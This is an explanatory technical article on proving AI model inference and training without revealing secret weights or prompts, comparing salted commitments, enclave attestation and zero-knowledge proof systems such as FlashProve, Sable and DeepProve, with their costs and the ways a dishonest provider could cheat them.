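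## Can secret tensors be checked without being shown?

An AI company may refuse to show its weights to anyone, and its customers may not want an auditor to read their prompts. In that case, the prover holds every tensor that a replay needs, but the verifier sees only hashes.

Even the hashes can reveal the data, because anyone who guesses a tensor correctly can hash the guess and see that it matches. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a processor core that computes ten million hashes per second can try them all in about seven minutes. A short prompt is just as easy to find if it appears on a list of likely questions. Weight tensors are usually too large to guess whole, but *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a scheme for proving how a language model was trained, warns that a single row of quantized weights covers only a small range of values. An auditor who guesses the values in a row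 could confirm the guess from a plain commitment.

Merkle proofs leak more information. To open one prompt, the prover also sends the hash of the neighboring prompt in the tree, so the verifier can test guesses about that prompt too. Identical tensors have identical hashes, so an auditor can also see when two customers sent the same prompt.

### Salted commitments

Hashing each tensor together with a secret random number, called a salt, stops the guessing:

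c = H(s ‖ X)

With a 32-byte salt s, someone who guesses X correctly can't confirm it without also guessing s, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The commitment binds the prover as firmly as before, as long as all salts have the same length. If lengths varied, the prover could move bytes from the end of the salt to the start of the tensor and open one commitment in two ways. *FlashProve-Next* puts a separate salt in every leaf of its Merkle tree, so opening one leaf doesn't expose its neighbor.

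The prover has to keep the salts safe. Each is as long as a SHA-256 hash, so storing them doubles the space the hashes take. The prover can instead compute every salt from one secret key, the run number and the tensor's position. But a prover who loses the key can't open any of the commitments, and if the key leaks, outsiders can test guesses against every old commitment.

Salts also make hashes harder to compare. If h1 is hashed with one salt as the output of f and another as the first input of g, the two hashes won't match, so all operators must share one salt for each tensor. For the same reason, nobody can compare a salted commitment to W1 with a hash that the model's owner published earlier. The prover should leave public tensors unsalted.

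Salts also make it easier for a dishonest prover to search for a favorable draw of records, because changing one salt changes the root without changing any data. Public randomness prevents such a search. In one mode of *FlashProve-Next*, however, the provider computes the draw alone, so the design takes enough samples to withstand 2⁶⁴ attempts.

### Replay inside an enclave

Salts keep the data secret, but the verifier still has to learn whether the computation was right. One way is to run the check in an enclave, as AFTUNE does for blocks of fine-tuning. To check g with a secret W2, the parties could proceed like this:

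1. The chip signs an attestation, which contains the hash of the program it has loaded and a fresh random number from the verifier. The verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key.
2. The prover sends h1, W2, r and h2, with their salts, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
3. The program checks the tensors against the entry for g under the published root R, then replays g.
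4. It signs a verdict of "pass" or "fail", together with R and the entry's position, so that the prover can't reuse the verdict for another run.

The verifier has to trust that nobody else has the manufacturer's signing keys, because anyone who does can sign an attestation for an enclave that doesn't exist. *FlashProve-Next* adds that the verifier must also trust the firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels (clues such as timing that reveal secret data). It also objects that attestation ties the check to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

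The verifier also has to trust that the program replays g, and the prover has to trust that it releases only the verdict. Even the verdict can leak information about W2 if the verifier is allowed to submit its own tensors, because it could then try guesses and see which one passes. The program should therefore accept only tensors that match the prover's commitments.

Physical attacks are a particular worry because the prover usually owns the machine. NVIDIA's declared threat model for H100 attestation excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that states can't base an agreement on chips from a handful of companies, and that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

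An enclave is still the practical choice for a company and a customer who both trust the chip's manufacturer. The check takes little more work than the replay, although a replay on a CPU is slower than one on a GPU.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof is a file, computed by the prover, which shows that the committed weights turn a given prompt into a given output. Anyone can check the file without seeing the weights or having to trust a chip.

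The prover first writes the computation as equations between whole numbers and commits to all the numbers. Random challenges then allow the verifier to check many equations at once. Suppose the prover claims that h1 = (3, 6) times W2 is (6, 9). The verifier picks a random column, say (1, 5), and multiplies both sides by it:

- the claimed result times the column is 6 × 1 + 9 × 5 = 51
- W2 times the column is (7, 5), and h1 times that is 3 × 7 + 6 × 5 = 51

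If the prover had claimed (6, 10), the first number would be 56. If the random numbers are drawn from a range of two billion, a false result passes with probability at most about one in two billion. W2 times the column is the same for every token, so for a text of thousands of tokens the check takes far less work than the multiplication.

As described, this check would reveal W2 times the column to the verifier, which leaks information about W2. In a zero-knowledge system, the prover computes such combinations, proves that they agree with the commitment, and masks whatever the verifier sees with random numbers. For steps such as exponentials, the prover proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

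These systems do arithmetic modulo a prime, so numbers wrap around when they get too large. For example, 3 × 6 = 1 modulo 17. A prover could use this wraparound to pass off a false computation, so the proof must also show that the numbers stay small enough. Floating-point arithmetic fits badly into this scheme because it rounds constantly, so most systems prove the computation of an integer version of the model.

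A valid proof also doesn't show which machine did the work, or when. *FlashProve-Next* describes its guarantee as showing that the prover has a correct trace. A provider could answer with a model that needs less compute and later prove the same answer with the real one. This wouldn't harm the customer, but it would matter to someone auditing how the provider used its chips.

### Two commitments to the same weights

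Proof systems use commitments that fit their equations, rather than the SHA-256 hash of a weight file. SHA-256 scrambles its input so thoroughly that proving anything about the weights behind the hash takes a lot of computation.

One common type encodes the weights as a longer list of numbers. For example, the weights 2 and 1 become the coefficients of P(x) = 2 + x. At x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, P is 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the prover builds a Merkle tree over these four values. Any other pair of weights gives a line that agrees with this one at no more than one point, so swapping the weights changes at least three of the four values. A few random openings are therefore likely to reveal the swap.

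The root of this tree has no visible relation to the hash of the file. A provider could publish the file hash of a good model next to a proof commitment to a weaker one. The file hash would be genuine and every proof would pass, but customers would get the weaker model.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) requires a registry to publish the weight commitment and a second hash that covers scales, lookup tables and other constants. The server must never supply these, because it could then choose the tables. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute both values. A fixed program converts the original weights to integers, so everyone gets the same commitment.

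If the weights are secret, an auditor or enclave that sees them once can compute both values. Alternatively, the prover can prove that the file hash is correct. Solberg measured 1.3 to 2.8 microseconds of GPU time to prove one 64-byte step of the hash function BLAKE3. At that rate, proving the hash of a 140 GB model would take about 50 minutes to two hours, which is practical once per release. This estimate is rough, because Solberg's measurement leaves out part of the final proof and the method doesn't hide the data. The prover would also have to prove that it converted the file to integers correctly.

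Some checks don't need the file hash. An outside evaluator who tests a secret model can ask for proofs during the test. If customers later receive proofs under the same commitment, they know they are getting the model that the evaluator tested.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. FlashProve proves inference with Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The prover uses a public 4-bit copy of the weights and replaces the floating-point steps with integers and tables.

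Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, give these figures for one H100 with 24 CPU cores:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed, 24 requests at a time | about 110 tokens per second |
| Proving speed, one request at a time | about 17 tokens per second |
| One-time commitment to the weights | 39 minutes |
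| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Verification on a CPU | 17 to 21 seconds |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | about 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

Proving an answer with FlashProve takes 72 times the GPU time of generating it with the serving program vLLM, running the model in an 8-bit format on eight H100s, so no provider will prove every answer. Proving one request in 1,000 would add about 7% to GPU time. FlashProve creates its proofs after the answers, so a customer can wait for the reply before deciding whether to ask for a proof.

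The speed of 110 tokens per second is measured in tokens that the model reads. Solberg explains that, by default, each proof checks only the single most likely token after the text. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies a looser test. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a provider could cut a reply short and still have a valid proof of the shorter version. Requests can't exceed 1,024 tokens.

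The integer arithmetic is a bigger problem for existing services. FlashProve's integer version gave a different most likely token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If mismatches were independent, a 100-token reply from the 16-bit model would match the integer version at every token less than 0.1% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues found that secretly compressing a different model's weights to four bits changed a similar share of tokens. A provider that wants to prove its answers exactly therefore has to serve the integer version.

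One commitment covers about 16 million requests, so a service handling a million requests a day would need a new one about every 16 days. Because the commitment hides the weights, a new one looks unrelated to the old, so the provider would have to show that the model hasn't changed.

The developers proved in Lean, a proof assistant, that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. But Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The release includes a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof.

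### Which arithmetic does each system prove?

Sable removes the mismatch by making the server run the function it proves. Solberg defined every step of the model in integers, including rounding, random sampling and the rule for ending a reply, and built a serving program that gives exactly these results. The customer supplies a random number that goes into the sampling seed, and the proof covers every token of the reply.

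For Qwen2.5-32B and 4,096 tokens, generating a proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, which costs 6.4 cents at rental prices. That is about 50 times as long as running the integer model and 90 times as long as ordinary 8-bit inference. The proof takes up 135 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds.

The integer model is somewhat less accurate than the 16-bit original. It chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions, compared with 95.5% for a standard 8-bit version. It scored 81.8% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original. The two scored within a percentage point of each other on school mathematics problems. The integer model generated text at 79% of the speed of the standard 8-bit version when handling 32 requests at a time.

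Sable suits only public models because its proofs don't hide the weights. In the toy commitment above, anyone who sees two of the four values can work out both weights. Each Sable proof similarly reveals the values at a few random positions in the longer list, and after about 19,000 proofs a client could calculate every weight.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves complete replies in zero knowledge, but for much smaller models. It proves 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, or up to 1,855 when several machines share the work. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. DeepProve also uses quantized numbers, and Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy. That is enough for a service built around the quantized model, but a quantized model with similar accuracy can still produce different tokens from the original.

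*FlashProve-Next*, by an independent researcher, does not change the server's floating-point arithmetic. It proves a random sample of operators, each on the inputs that the server recorded, and accepts results within a rounding tolerance. In tests, it rejected none of about 3.8 million honest results. By default, though, a provider can falsify just under half of the computation in every reply and always pass. Lowering this limit to 10% makes proving take 6.6 times as long, and proving already takes 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

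| System | Arithmetic in the proof | Match with the ordinary model | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | integer version of a 4-bit model | different top token at 6.8% to 9.4% of positions | yes |
| Sable | 8-bit integer model, served as proved | different top token at 13.7% of positions | no |
| DeepProve | quantized model | no significant loss of accuracy | yes |
| FlashProve-Next | samples of the server's own floating-point results | within a rounding tolerance | intended, but the argument for the fastest version is incomplete |

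Sable gives the clearest guarantee for public weights. FlashProve is the most convincing system so far for secret weights, provided the customer accepts answers from the integer model.

### A design for proving frontier training

No one has proved a large training run this way. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design for it, which they think could lead to a working proof of concept in about 36 months. It avoids integer versions of the model by proving small samples of the real floating-point computation:

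1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that covers the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. At every step, the GPUs hash six tensors per layer, including the layer's input and output. They use Poseidon, a hash function that is much easier to prove than SHA-256.
3. Devices on the network cables hash the traffic between machines, so that the developer can't invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.
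4. Once an auditor has signed the end of the record, a random draw selects a step. The developer reruns it and proves that the tensors match the published hashes and that randomly chosen entries follow from them, with the GPU's own rounding.

The verifier sees neither the weights nor the model's architecture. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run for a model with 405 billion weights. Repeatable kernels would add 1.6% to 8.2%, and hashing would add 0.5% to 1.5%. Storing the weights from the latest 100 steps would take 81 TB.

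These estimates are optimistic. The figure for repeatable kernels comes from a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. The hashing figure assumes a faster kernel than the one measured, which added 1.6% to 3.3%. Splitting individual matrices across GPUs, which is common for large models, would add more overhead, because the existing repeatable settings for combining the pieces reduce bandwidth by 64% to 89%. The total also leaves out the work of producing the proofs. An earlier estimate put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at a factor of about 500,000, but it presumably included that work, so it isn't comparable to this total.

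The design covers only the initial training of dense models in a single data center. The paper lists 13 open problems, including mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, which are both central to current frontier systems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the hardest engineering problem is working out exactly how each tensor appears in the network traffic, because without that the hashes from the cables can't be tied to the computation.
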